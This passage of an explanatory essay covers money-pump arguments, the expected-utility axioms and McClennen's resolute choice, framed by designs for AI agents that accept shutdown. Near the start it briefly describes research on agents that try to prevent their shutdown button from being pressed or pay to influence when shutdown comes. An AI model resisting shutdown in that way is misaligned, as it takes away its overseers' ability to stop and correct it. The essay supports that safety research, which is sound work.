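# Resolute choice, money pumps and shutdown: can an AI agent without expected-utility preferences avoid dominated plans?

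## Preferences, plans and dominated choices

Resolute choice means settling on a whole plan at the start and carrying it out, even at points where the agent would otherwise have chosen differently. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed it as a defence for agents whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Critics of such preferences argue that a trader can lead these agents, through a series of trades they find acceptable, to pay for something they could have kept for free. Does McClennen's defence work, and could an artificial agent rely on it?

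The question arises for AI because some designs for agents that accept shutdown deliberately break an axiom. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown, and a POST agent has no preference between trajectories that end at different times. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports an early trial of the idea, in which agents in environments unlike those they were trained in were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when shutdown came. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, instead rank the shutdown instruction strictly above every task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for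 ignoring it. If breaking an axiom commits an agent to dominated choices, these designs have a drawback that their builders must either accept or engineer around.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is the limiting case, with one outcome at probability 1. The description of an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X, that is, when X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X. Expected utility theory then holds that there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

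X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X and the sums run over all outcomes. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, four axioms are enough to guarantee this. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four, and the everyday violations below are his.

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. Someone's preferences are incomplete if, for example, she finds an apple and an orange so different that she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

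Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. A coffee drinker might violate this requirement. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in those cases she prefers less sugar for her health. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Her preferences form a cycle, although each is sensible enough on its own.

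If XpZ is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, independence requires that whenever X ≻ Y, XpZ ≻ YpZ for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with each option mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing (two thirds of one half is one third), so her preferences violate independence. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M), while the second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), which is the reverse inequality. The example simplifies a paradox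 due to the economist Maurice Allais, and many people's preferences follow the same pattern.

Continuity, the last axiom, requires that probabilities can always outweigh differences in value. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. A person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. An agent built the way Benavoli and colleagues suggest also violates it. Gustafsson concedes that his argument against such preferences is not quite a money-pump argument, because the exploiter always runs a tiny risk of having to pay out. The dispute over plans is mostly about the other three axioms.

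### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that prefers neither of two options, X and Y, is either indifferent between them (X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X) or has a preferential gap (neither holds). Only a gap violates completeness. An observer cannot distinguish the two from a single choice, because the agent might flip a coin in either case.

Improving one option slightly can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If an agent has no preference between an apple and an orange, but prefers the apple with a dime added to the orange, it was indifferent. If it still has no preference, it has a gap. Making an option slightly worse also works. Gustafsson calls this souring. A souring of A, written A−, is certainly worse than A in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The agent has a gap between A and B if A ≻ A−, but it has no preference between A and B or between A− and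 B. With transitive preferences, this pattern can't be indifference, since anything exactly as good as A must be better than A−.

A large enough improvement to one option can close a preferential gap. If the apple came with a thousand dollars, for example, the agent would presumably prefer it to the orange. This can be modeled with a set of utility functions instead of a single one, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes as popular among philosophers. Suppose one function gives the apple 10 and the orange 8, another gives the apple 8 and the orange 10, and the agent has a preference only where the two agree. Adding a dime worth 0.1 on both scales to the apple leaves the two rankings different, but an improvement worth 3 puts the apple first in both.

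Gustafsson stipulates the souring test because completeness would have no practical content without some such test. We could relabel all the indifferences of an agent that satisfies expected utility theory as gaps, and the agent would behave exactly as before and be no easier for traders to exploit. He also doesn't count it as a gap when an agent has merely not yet compared two options. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank the options in a certain way if one were to compare them, so an agent can have a preference between options it has never compared, just as a calculator can add two numbers it has never added.

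### Decision trees, plans and domination

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order in which they occur. In the usual drawings, as Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains, squares mark the points where the agent chooses, circles mark the points where chance decides, and each branch ends in a final outcome. The coffee drinker can serve as an example. She starts with A, the cup with one lump, and a trader makes her up to three offers:

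| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap A for C | She goes on to offer 2 | She keeps A |
| 2. Swap C for B | She goes on to offer 3 | She keeps C |
| 3. Swap B for A− | She ends with A− | She keeps B |

Here A− is the cup with one lump, minus a small fee. She prefers A to B, presumably by some margin, so the trader can set the fee low enough that she also prefers A− to B.

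A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point that the agent may reach while following it. This tree has four plans. The agent can refuse at once and keep A, accept one offer and end with C, accept two and end with B, or accept all three and end with A−. If a tree also has chance events, a plan must include an instruction for each possible outcome.

A plan is dominated if the agent ranks its result below the result of another available plan. Accepting all three offers is dominated by refusing from the start, because the agent ends up with the same cup of coffee and less money. The fee need not be money, but it must be something the agent cares about, since an agent that did not care about money would not be irrational to give it away.

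When outcomes depend on chance, "ranks below" can mean two things. Suppose lottery X pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A soured version of X pays $9 on heads and loses $1 on tails, so it is worse in every state of the world, however the coin falls. Another lottery pays nothing on heads and $9 on tails. Before the toss, anyone who likes money will rank it below X, since it offers the same odds of a smaller prize, but if the coin lands tails, she would rather have held it. The difference matters because a ranking made before the toss generally reflects an attitude to risk, which is what the parties to a dispute about independence disagree on. An option that is worse in every state is worse whatever one's attitude to risk. Gustafsson therefore builds his money pump against independence so that the victim ends up worse off in every state.

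### Four ways of choosing

What the coffee drinker ends up with depends on how she goes about choosing, even though her preferences stay the same throughout.

If she chooses myopically, she treats each offer as if it were the only one she would get. She prefers C to A, so she accepts. She prefers B to C and accepts again, and then pays the fee because she prefers A− to B.

A naive agent looks further ahead. She surveys all the plans, picks one that looks best, and starts on it without asking whether she will keep to it. When her preferences are cyclic, none of the four outcomes is best, because each is beaten by another. Gustafsson therefore gives her a weaker rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. This rule excludes A−, because A meets that condition, and leaves A, B and C. So she may set out for B and accept two offers. By the third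 offer A is no longer available, so nothing excludes A−, and she pays the fee.

A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which means that she predicts her own later choices and works back from the end of the tree. At the third offer she would take A− over B, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A−. She would rather keep C, since she prefers C to A and so presumably to A minus a fee. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with C, which she prefers to A. She swaps once, stops, and pays nothing. In the debate about shutdown, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists backward induction among six assumptions from which Thornley derives that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed.

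A resolute agent also looks ahead, but she does not reject a plan because she predicts that she would later prefer to abandon it. Suppose she plans to swap twice and stop at B. When the third offer comes, she turns down A−, which she would have taken without the plan, and she too pays nothing. Both she and the sophisticated agent are dynamically consistent, meaning that each carries out the plan she adopted. The sophisticated agent does this by rejecting in advance every plan she expects to abandon.

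Economists first studied these ways of choosing in cases where tastes change. Lotito traces the problem to Robert Strotz's 1956 work on consumers who depart from their own spending plans, and illustrates it with Peter Hammond's example of a potential addict. The man would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and likes addiction least. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. If he chooses myopically, he ends up addicted. If he is sophisticated, he never starts, and if he is resolute, he tries the drug and stops, which is the best result by his original ranking. It is doubtful how much this case supports resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute choice is the same as sophisticated choice when an agent's attitudes change, and its defenders typically have in mind preferences that violate independence. The coffee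 drinker is closer to their concern in one respect, because her preferences never change and her trouble comes entirely from their structure.

### What the agent knows

A loss counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew the whole sequence of offers in advance. If an investor loses money to an insider who knew more than she did, the loss doesn't show that her preferences are irrational. Gustafsson holds that a money pump is convincing only if the exploiter doesn't rely on any knowledge of what will happen that the agent lacks. He considers it irrelevant how likely the agent is to meet such an exploiter, because whether preferences are rational should not depend on luck. The frequency of such offers still matters to someone who builds agents, because it affects how much the agents lose, but it doesn't affect whether their preferences are rational.

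The condition rules out the three swaps as an argument against cycles, because a coffee drinker who knows what is coming can choose in the sophisticated way and stop at C. Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. The trader now asks for the fee first, and if she pays it, she keeps her cup and ends with A−. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, C in exchange for A. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between A− and B, so she pays. She knows the whole tree, and this foresight leads her to pay even though three refusals would have left her with A for free. A resolute drinker can plan to refuse all three offers and keep both her coffee and her money, provided that she turns down C at the last offer even though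 she prefers it to A.

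## How a money pump catches an agent that violates independence

A money pump that charges its fee at the start of the tree also works against an agent whose preferences violate independence, even if those preferences don't form a cycle. In the earlier example with prizes of $1 million and $3 million, let A be the sure $1 million, B the one-in-two chance of $3 million, and C nothing. Let E be an event with probability 2/3, such as a fair die landing on a number from 1 to 4. The two-in-three chance of $1 million is then "A if E, else C", and the one-in-three chance of $3 million is "B if E, else C". The agent prefers A to B, but prefers "B if E, else C" to "A if E, else C".

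### The tree

Gustafsson calls the tree that exploits this pattern the Independence Money Pump. He credits the idea to Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988) and Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010). Steele's paper criticises Hammond's case for the axioms and replaces it with a sure-loss argument. The agent starts out holding "B if E" and knows everything that follows.

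1. Before the die roll, a trader offers to go away for a small fee. If she pays, she keeps "B if E", less the fee in every outcome, and gets no more offers.
2. If she refuses, the die decides whether E occurs. If it doesn't, she ends with C.
3. If E does occur, she now holds B, and the trader offers to swap it for A at no charge.

She has three plans: pay the fee, refuse it and keep B, or refuse it and swap B for A. Reasoning back from the end, she sees that she would accept the swap because she prefers A to B, so refusing the fee amounts to holding "A if E". She prefers "B if E" by some margin, so she pays the fee to get it if the fee is small enough. But she could have had the same lottery without the fee by refusing and then keeping B.

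### Putting numbers on it

To see how much is at stake, we need a rule that generates such preferences. The rank-dependent models, which Diecidue and Wakker (2000), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, attribute to Quiggin and Schmeidler, are a popular source. A rank-dependent rule starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ ordered from worst to best,

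V(X) = u(x₁) + Σ w(Pᵢ)·[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n,

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The weighting function w never decreases as the probability rises, and it runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the rule is just expected utility.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, has this form. A convex w, one that gets steeper as the probability rises, describes someone who avoids risk. The less likely a benefit is, the smaller the weight she gives it relative to its probability. Finding a third million less useful than the first is a different kind of caution, and it shows up in the utilities rather than in w.

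Gustafsson states his pump in letters, without numbers, so the weights and utilities here are this report's own illustration. Let w(p) = p/(2 − p), which is convex, and let nothing, $1 million and $3 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2.9. These utilities are almost proportional to the money, so nearly all of this agent's caution comes from w. Let the fee lower the utility of every outcome by 0.03, or roughly $30,000.

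| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | w(1) × 1 | 1 |
| B | w(1/2) × 2.9 = 1/3 × 2.9 | 0.967 |
| A if E | w(2/3) × 1 = 1/2 × 1 | 0.50 |
| B if E | w(1/3) × 2.9 = 1/5 × 2.9 | 0.58 |
| B if E, less the fee | −0.03 + 1/5 × 2.9 | 0.55 |

She prefers A to B and "B if E" to "A if E", as required. Any utility for $3 million between 2.5 and 3 times that of $1 million would produce the same reversal. She prefers B to A only if $3 million is worth more than 3 times as much to her as $1 million, but she prefers "B if E" to "A if E" if it is worth more than 2.5 times as much, because w shrinks a one-in-three chance to 0.2 and a two-in-three chance to 0.5. For an expected-utility maximiser, the threshold is 2 in both comparisons. With the utilities above, such an agent would prefer B both before and after the die roll, and the trader would get nothing.

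Researchers who study human choice have long known this kind of reversal as the common-ratio effect. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec recalls that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained it similarly in 1979, by proposing that people transform probabilities into decision weights.

### What each way of choosing yields

A fair coin, independent of the die, determines whether B wins or loses, so there are three equally likely cases. The table gives the agent's final utility in each.

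| Way of choosing | What she does | E, and B wins | E, and B loses | No E | Value before the roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Pays the fee | 2.87 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Naive | Refuses, then swaps B for A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Resolute | Refuses, then keeps B | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

The sophisticated agent pays the fee because she foresees the swap. Paying is worth 0.55 to her and not paying is worth 0.50. She would pay any fee below 0.08 to avoid a free offer that she could decline. The naive agent compares all three plans and starts on the one worth 0.58, but abandons it if E occurs, because A then looks better than B. The course she actually follows was worth 0.50 at the outset. A myopic agent takes the same path, since she prefers keeping her lottery without paying a fee, and prefers A to B. Only the resolute agent gets the 0.58. To do so, if E occurs, she has to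 turn down an option worth 1 for one worth 0.967.

The naive agent loses more than the sophisticated one, 0.08 against 0.03, by the agent's own ranking before the roll. But only the sophisticated agent does worse in every state, ending with 0.03 less than if she had refused the fee and kept B. The naive agent loses 1.9 if B would have won, gains 1 if B would have lost, and neither gains nor loses if E fails. The case against the naive agent therefore still depends on attitudes to risk.

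In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) also gives a simpler tree, with just the chance event and then the choice between A and B. The agent can't satisfy her preferences at both times, because planning to take A goes against her ranking of the plans before the roll, and planning to keep B goes against her ranking of the options after it. She loses no money in this tree, which is why the fee matters to the argument. Adding the opening offer turns the conflict into a certain loss for an agent who foresees it.

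Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, sets a stricter test of dynamic consistency than whether an agent carries out the plan she adopts. To pass, the agent must choose in the tree as she would if she had to settle every choice before any chance event. The sophisticated agent in the example fails because she pays the fee in the tree but would refuse it and keep B if she had to decide in advance. Etchart-Vincent describes sophisticated planning as a second-best procedure because an agent who rules out the plans she would abandon may also rule out the plan she likes most.

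### Allais and Ellsberg preferences

The best-known violations of independence have a slightly different structure, and the pump above doesn't always catch them. We can picture the gambles in Maurice Allais's original paradox as a random draw of one ticket from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
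| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them rich for certain, and L4 to L3, because they will probably get nothing either way. Yet L1 differs from L2 exactly as L3 differs from L4. The pairs differ only in the prize on the last 89 tickets, which is the same for both lotteries within each pair.

A rank-dependent rule with a convex weighting function can produce these preferences, but the agent in the illustration doesn't have them. To have them with her weights, and with $1 million at utility 1, she would need to give $5 million a utility between about 1.11 and 1.38. She already gives $3 million a utility of 2.9, so she would take L2 over L1. An agent can therefore violate independence in one place without violating it in every well-known case.

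Daniel Ellsberg's paradox concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and a winning bet pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, since they know the chance of red. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", since they know the chance of black or yellow is two in three. Again, the two bets in each pair have the same result if the ball is yellow, because both lose in the first pair and both win in the second.

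Neither pattern includes a preference between the differing parts on their own. In the Allais case, these parts are what tickets 1 to 11 offer, either $1 million for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If the agent prefers one to the other, then one of her two Allais preferences reverses that preference, and the Independence Money Pump applies. If she is indifferent between them, the pump does not apply.

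Gustafsson therefore builds another tree, the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump, adapting a 1968 argument by Howard Raiffa. An agent with Allais preferences starts with a gamble on a fair coin that gives her L3 on heads and L2 on tails. Before the toss, a trader offers to go away for one small fee. If she refuses, he comes back after the toss and offers her a swap for two fees. On heads he offers L4 for her L3, and on tails he offers L1 for her L2. As long as the fees are small, she accepts in both cases.

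If she keeps what the coin gives her, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If she makes the swap she prefers on each side of the coin, she has the same odds but is two fees poorer. She foresees this and pays one fee at the start, which leaves her worse off in every state than if she had refused all the offers.

The same construction works for Ellsberg preferences, even though nobody knows how many balls are black. Suppose she holds the bet on "red or yellow" if the coin lands heads and the bet on black if it lands tails. On heads she would pay to switch to "black or yellow", and on tails she would pay to switch to red. With or without the switches, each colour wins on exactly one side of the coin, so her chance of $100 is one half whatever the urn contains. She has both preferences because she wants to avoid unknown probabilities, but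 her overall chance was already known before she switched, so she gets nothing in return for the fees.

This argument needs a premise that the Independence Money Pump doesn't, because the agent has to prefer paying one fee to paying two when the prizes fall in different states. Gustafsson assumes that one gamble is worse than another if each of its outcomes can be matched with an equally likely outcome of the other that is better by the same kind of small improvement. This assumption is hard to reject on grounds of caution, since the worse gamble is at least as likely to turn out badly. He points out that Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

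### Violations that stop short of a reversal

The Independence Money Pump works only against an agent that prefers A to B but prefers "B if E" to "A if E". The independence axiom is stricter, because an agent that prefers A to B also violates it by being indifferent between "A if E" and "B if E".

Gustafsson turns indifference into a reversal. Since the agent prefers A to B by some margin, there is a soured version of A, A−, that she still prefers to B. She was indifferent between "A if E" and "B if E", and replacing A with A− makes the first slightly worse, so she prefers "B if E" to "A− if E". These two preferences form the pattern the pump requires. The step relies on transitivity and on the principle that souring one possible outcome of a lottery makes the lottery worse. It is not available if the agent has a preferential gap between "A if E" and "B if E". In that case Gustafsson has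 to rely on completeness, which has to be defended with a separate money pump.

Gustafsson uses a theory that nobody would hold to show that a defender of expected utility theory must rule out more than reversals. Suppose outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling", and the value of a lottery is its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. These preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they never reverse. But a good outcome is better than a neutral one, while an even chance of good or cancelling has the same value, zero, as an even chance of neutral or cancelling. No expected-utility function can represent that. The full case for independence therefore needs more premises than the case against the agent with the die.

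### What the pump assumes

For that agent, Gustafsson lists six premises.

| Premise | Its part in the example |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | When she considers the fee, she predicts what she would do if E occurred |
| Separability (**the premise that resolute choice denies**) | If E occurs, she should choose between A and B as if nothing else had ever been possible |
| Preference by a margin | Some fee is small enough that she would still rather pay it than hold "A if E" |
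| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free |
| Possibility | The tree could arise, with all three plans open to her |
| No rational luck | If preferences force irrational conduct in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation |

Backward induction assumes that she would choose rationally after refusing the fee, which is hard to justify if refusing is itself irrational. Gustafsson avoids this problem because paying, the choice the argument recommends, ends the tree, so she never has to trust her own judgment after a mistake. Suppose, for contradiction, that refusing is not irrational. Then she can reach the last offer without having made a mistake, and she can trust herself to choose rationally there, which means taking A. But refusing then gets her "A if E", which she likes less than paying, so refusing is irrational, contradicting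 the supposition.

A defender of the sophisticated agent might instead question whether all three plans are open to her. At the opening offer she can't make her later self keep B, so perhaps she never could have had the 0.58, and paying was the best she could do. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable, given her preferences. He is criticizing the preferences themselves, which are the reason she can't count on herself to keep B. His reply seems right, but it leaves open whether she has to choose in the sophisticated way.

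The arithmetic also assumes that the agent treats a two-in-three chance of a one-in-two chance as a one-in-three chance. Etchart-Vincent notes that someone who refuses to collapse the stages of a lottery in this way can violate independence and still pass the stricter test of consistency, although she thinks this refusal makes calculating in decision trees awkward. In the example, such an agent might prefer "A if E" to "B if E" when the die comes first, and still prefer the one-in-three chance of $3 million when it is a single draw. She would then have no reason to pay.

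The resolute agent needs no such device. She accepts the probabilities, knows the tree, and agrees that paying the fee would be foolish. She disagrees with Gustafsson about the last offer. Once E has occurred, C is no longer available, and separability requires her to choose between A and B as she would if the choice had come with no earlier stages. Separability therefore makes A the only rational choice there, and the argument by contradiction depends on this. The resolute agent keeps B because doing so is part of the plan she ranked highest when she might still have ended up with nothing.

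## Resolute choice and the condition it gives up

By keeping B, the resolute agent lets her choice depend on a part of the tree she can no longer reach. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) lists several plausible conditions on choice over time and shows that together they imply the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent that violates independence must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, and McClennen argues that it should be separability.

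### Four conditions on a plan

The agent with the die has three plans: Keep (refuse the fee and keep B), Pay (pay the fee) and Swap (refuse the fee and take A). Before the roll, they are worth 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50 to her. McClennen's conditions concern which plans she finds acceptable when she compares them all at the start, and which ways of continuing she finds acceptable at a later point. Lotito gives the formal versions, as does Faria (2016) in *Time, Hope, and Independence*.

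Under *simple reduction*, when an agent makes a single choice at the start, a plan is acceptable exactly when the lottery it leads to is acceptable. For example, the agent might give a clerk written instructions for one of the three plans and leave the clerk to deal with the trader. Only outcomes and probabilities count, so the agent would tell the clerk to follow Keep.

*Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence*, or coincidence for short, requires her to accept the same plans whether she settles on a plan once and for all or makes each choice herself as it comes. Keep is her only acceptable plan in the clerk's version, so it must be her only acceptable plan in the original tree too. Simple reduction and coincidence together make up what McClennen calls *plan reduction*, the condition that in any tree, a plan is acceptable exactly when its lottery is.

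*Dynamic consistency* requires that if at least one plan she accepted at the start can lead to a later point, she must accept at that point exactly the continuations of the plans she accepted at the start. The plan Keep leads to the last offer if E occurs, so keeping B must be her only acceptable choice at that offer.

*Separability* requires that at a later point she accept exactly what she would accept if a new problem began there, with no history and no other branches. If she were simply offered a choice between A and B, she would take A. So A must be her only acceptable choice at the last offer, and she can't satisfy all four conditions.

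| Way of choosing | Simple reduction | Coincidence | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Satisfies | Satisfies | **Violates** | Satisfies |
| Sophisticated | Satisfies | **Violates** | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Resolute | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies | **Violates** |

The naive agent, whom McClennen calls myopic, adopts Keep and then takes A. The sophisticated agent would give the clerk instructions for Keep, but if she must make the choices herself, she treats Keep as unavailable and adopts Pay. She applies coincidence only to plans she expects to carry through. Lotito reports that the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra defend her by calling a plan like Keep "self-deceiving" for someone who knows what she will later prefer. The resolute agent adopts Keep and keeps B, although she would have taken A from the stranger.

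McClennen separates conditions that some accounts combine into a single condition of reduction. His finer list makes clear that the sophisticated agent calculates compound probabilities correctly, but denies that she could always carry out for herself a plan she could hand to a clerk. On the accounts with a single condition, she appears to violate reduction, as though she had trouble with the probabilities.

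Faria defends another way out, rejecting plan reduction because people may care when they learn the outcome. Someone who likes to stay hopeful might prefer a lottery that resolves late to the same lottery resolved at once. Faria finds that agents in David Kreps and Evan Porteus's model, which allows such preferences, satisfy dynamic consistency and separability but violate plan reduction. This defence suits people who care about timing, but not the agent with the die, who cares only about how much money she ends up with and how likely she is to get it.

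### From the conditions to independence

The conflict doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Lotito illustrates this by retelling Howard Raiffa's story about an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get some prize Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 you announce what you would choose after a white ball, at 9:00 you draw, and at 9:05 you choose.

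Raiffa asks whether your choice at 9:05 would depend on what Q was, and whether your announcement at 8:55 would differ from your choice at 9:05. It seems that both answers should be no. But if Q is $1 million, the two possible announcements amount to the first pair of lotteries in Allais's paradox, and if Q is nothing, they amount to the second pair. Anyone who answers no to both questions must make the same announcement in both cases, and so can't have Allais preferences.

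Hammond turned this line of thought into a theorem. In McClennen's terms, the derivation of independence starts with an agent who prefers lottery X to lottery Y, and with any third lottery Z. In the tree, there is a probability p that she gets to choose between X and Y, and otherwise she gets Z. She has two plans, one leading to the lottery XpZ and the other to YpZ.

1. If she faced only the choice between X and Y, she would accept only X, by simple reduction.
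2. By separability, she also accepts only X when she reaches that choice inside the tree.
3. By dynamic consistency, the plan to take X is then the only plan she accepts at the start. If she accepted the plan to take Y, she would have to accept Y later.
4. By coincidence, it is also the only plan she would accept if she had to settle everything with a single choice at the start.
5. By simple reduction, she accepts only XpZ in a choice between XpZ and YpZ, which means that she prefers XpZ.

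That is the independence axiom. Let X be the $1 million, Y the gamble on $3 million, Z nothing, and p = 2/3. Then the agent with the die would have to prefer "A if E" to "B if E", the reverse of her actual preference. People often summarize the result as "dynamic consistency plus separability yields independence". Those two conditions are the main premises, but the argument also requires plan reduction to get from plans to lotteries.

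The derivation reaches the full axiom without the extra premises that Gustafsson's money pump required for an agent who prefers A to B but is indifferent between "A if E" and "B if E". It can do so because dynamic consistency is very demanding. This agent ranks Keep and Swap equally, so she might adopt Keep and then take A when E occurs. She has then violated dynamic consistency, but according to her ranking before the roll, she has lost nothing. Someone who thinks that only losses count against an agent could therefore reject this strict form of dynamic consistency and still object to money pumps.

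Hammond divides the premises differently. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) explain in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* that he requires agents to behave in any part of a tree as they would if that part stood alone, which combines dynamic consistency with separability. He also requires that trees offering the same lotteries lead to the same results, and calls this consequentialism. The economist Mark Machina uses the same word for what McClennen calls separability.

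Hammond's premises imply not only independence but also that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Huntley and Troffaes prove a related result without assuming that outcomes have utilities or that events have probabilities, and they also find that the agent needs a complete and transitive ranking. So agents with preferential gaps or cycles also conflict with these conditions, and have a reason to consider what happens without separability. Hammond first published his argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He regards a 2022 paper as an advance on it, in which he starts from the aim of avoiding predictably regrettable consequences and again derives completeness, transitivity and independence.

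*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an essay from the AI alignment community, starts from a related idea, roughly that agents would choose to behave as they do if given the choice. This describes the resolute agent better than the sophisticated one, who would gladly let the clerk make her later choice. But the essay's first axiom is consequentialism, which a resolute agent would probably object to.

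### McClennen's pragmatic argument

According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen holds that a condition is an axiom of rational choice only if violating it leads agents to pursue their aims less effectively than they could have. By the agent's own ranking before the roll, the resolute agent loses nothing by violating separability, and the other two agents do worse while satisfying it. McClennen therefore concludes that separability is not a requirement of rationality and that an argument for independence that relies on it fails.

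The sophisticated agent can also prefer to avoid free information. Suppose there is no fee and she must choose whether to receive A or B if E occurs. If she has to choose before the roll, she picks B and holds a lottery worth 0.58. If she can first find out how the die landed, she foresees that she would take A, so her lottery is worth only 0.50. She would therefore pay up to 0.08 not to be told. Machina counts this aversion to free information against sophisticated choice, and Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, looks for forms of resolute choice that prevent it. A resolute agent values the two situations equally because she would stick with B in both.

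None of this helps if the agent won't keep B when the time comes. McClennen treats her as a series of selves, one for each point in time. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he later described the aim of his 1990 book as making room for agents who can coordinate with their future selves. On this view, sophisticated choice treats the selves as if they were separate people. McClennen expects resolute choice to be feasible when both the earlier and the later self do better by it.

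In the tree with the fee, both the earlier and the later self do better if the agent is resolute. If the agent is sophisticated, the earlier self pays the fee, and if E then occurs, the later self holds B less the fee, which is worth 0.937 to her. If the agent is resolute, the later self holds B without having paid, which is worth 0.967. The earlier self gets 0.58 instead of 0.55.

But McClennen's test gives a different result in the tree without the opening offer. There, a sophisticated agent takes A if E occurs, so her later self gets 1, whereas resoluteness would leave her later self with 0.967. The earlier self still gains from resoluteness, but the later self is worse off. McClennen's explanation of why an agent would stick to her plan is therefore most convincing where the alternative is to pay a fee in advance. Even there, the later self would do best if the earlier self trusted her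 to keep B and she then took A.

His later work seems to accept this restriction. As *McClennen on Resolute Choice* summarises it, the agent must be able to defend a plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out, because coordinating over time saves resources that she values at both times.

If the agent is treated as several selves, it can also be unclear which plan they should follow. Lotito extends resolute choice to games in which two players with different preferences take turns. In some of these games, two outcomes are each better for both players than the one backward induction leads to, and mutual benefit alone doesn't settle which to aim for. Lotito suggests that the players would have to bargain. The agent with the die avoids this problem by choosing according to her ranking at the start, but mutual benefit doesn't explain why her first self should have that authority.

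A more basic objection is that success may be the wrong test. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek discusses the philosopher David Velleman's argument that it is a theoretical question which method of choosing is correct. We can't settle that question by choosing the method that will serve us best, as we might choose a plan, because we would already need a method for making that choice, and its correctness is the point at issue.

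Defenders of expected utility theory can't make full use of this objection, because they appeal to success themselves. As Verbeek points out, the money-pump argument rests on the assumption that a way of choosing is defective if it fails by the agent's own standards. McClennen must also assume that the success of resolute choice is evidence that it is rational. A critic can consistently accept the first assumption without accepting the second. Verbeek rejects both and concludes that any of the three ways of choosing can be acceptable in some circumstances.

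Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone who builds artificial agents. A method that reliably keeps an agent from paying for what it could have had for free is useful whether or not philosophers call the method rational.

### Machina and the risks already borne

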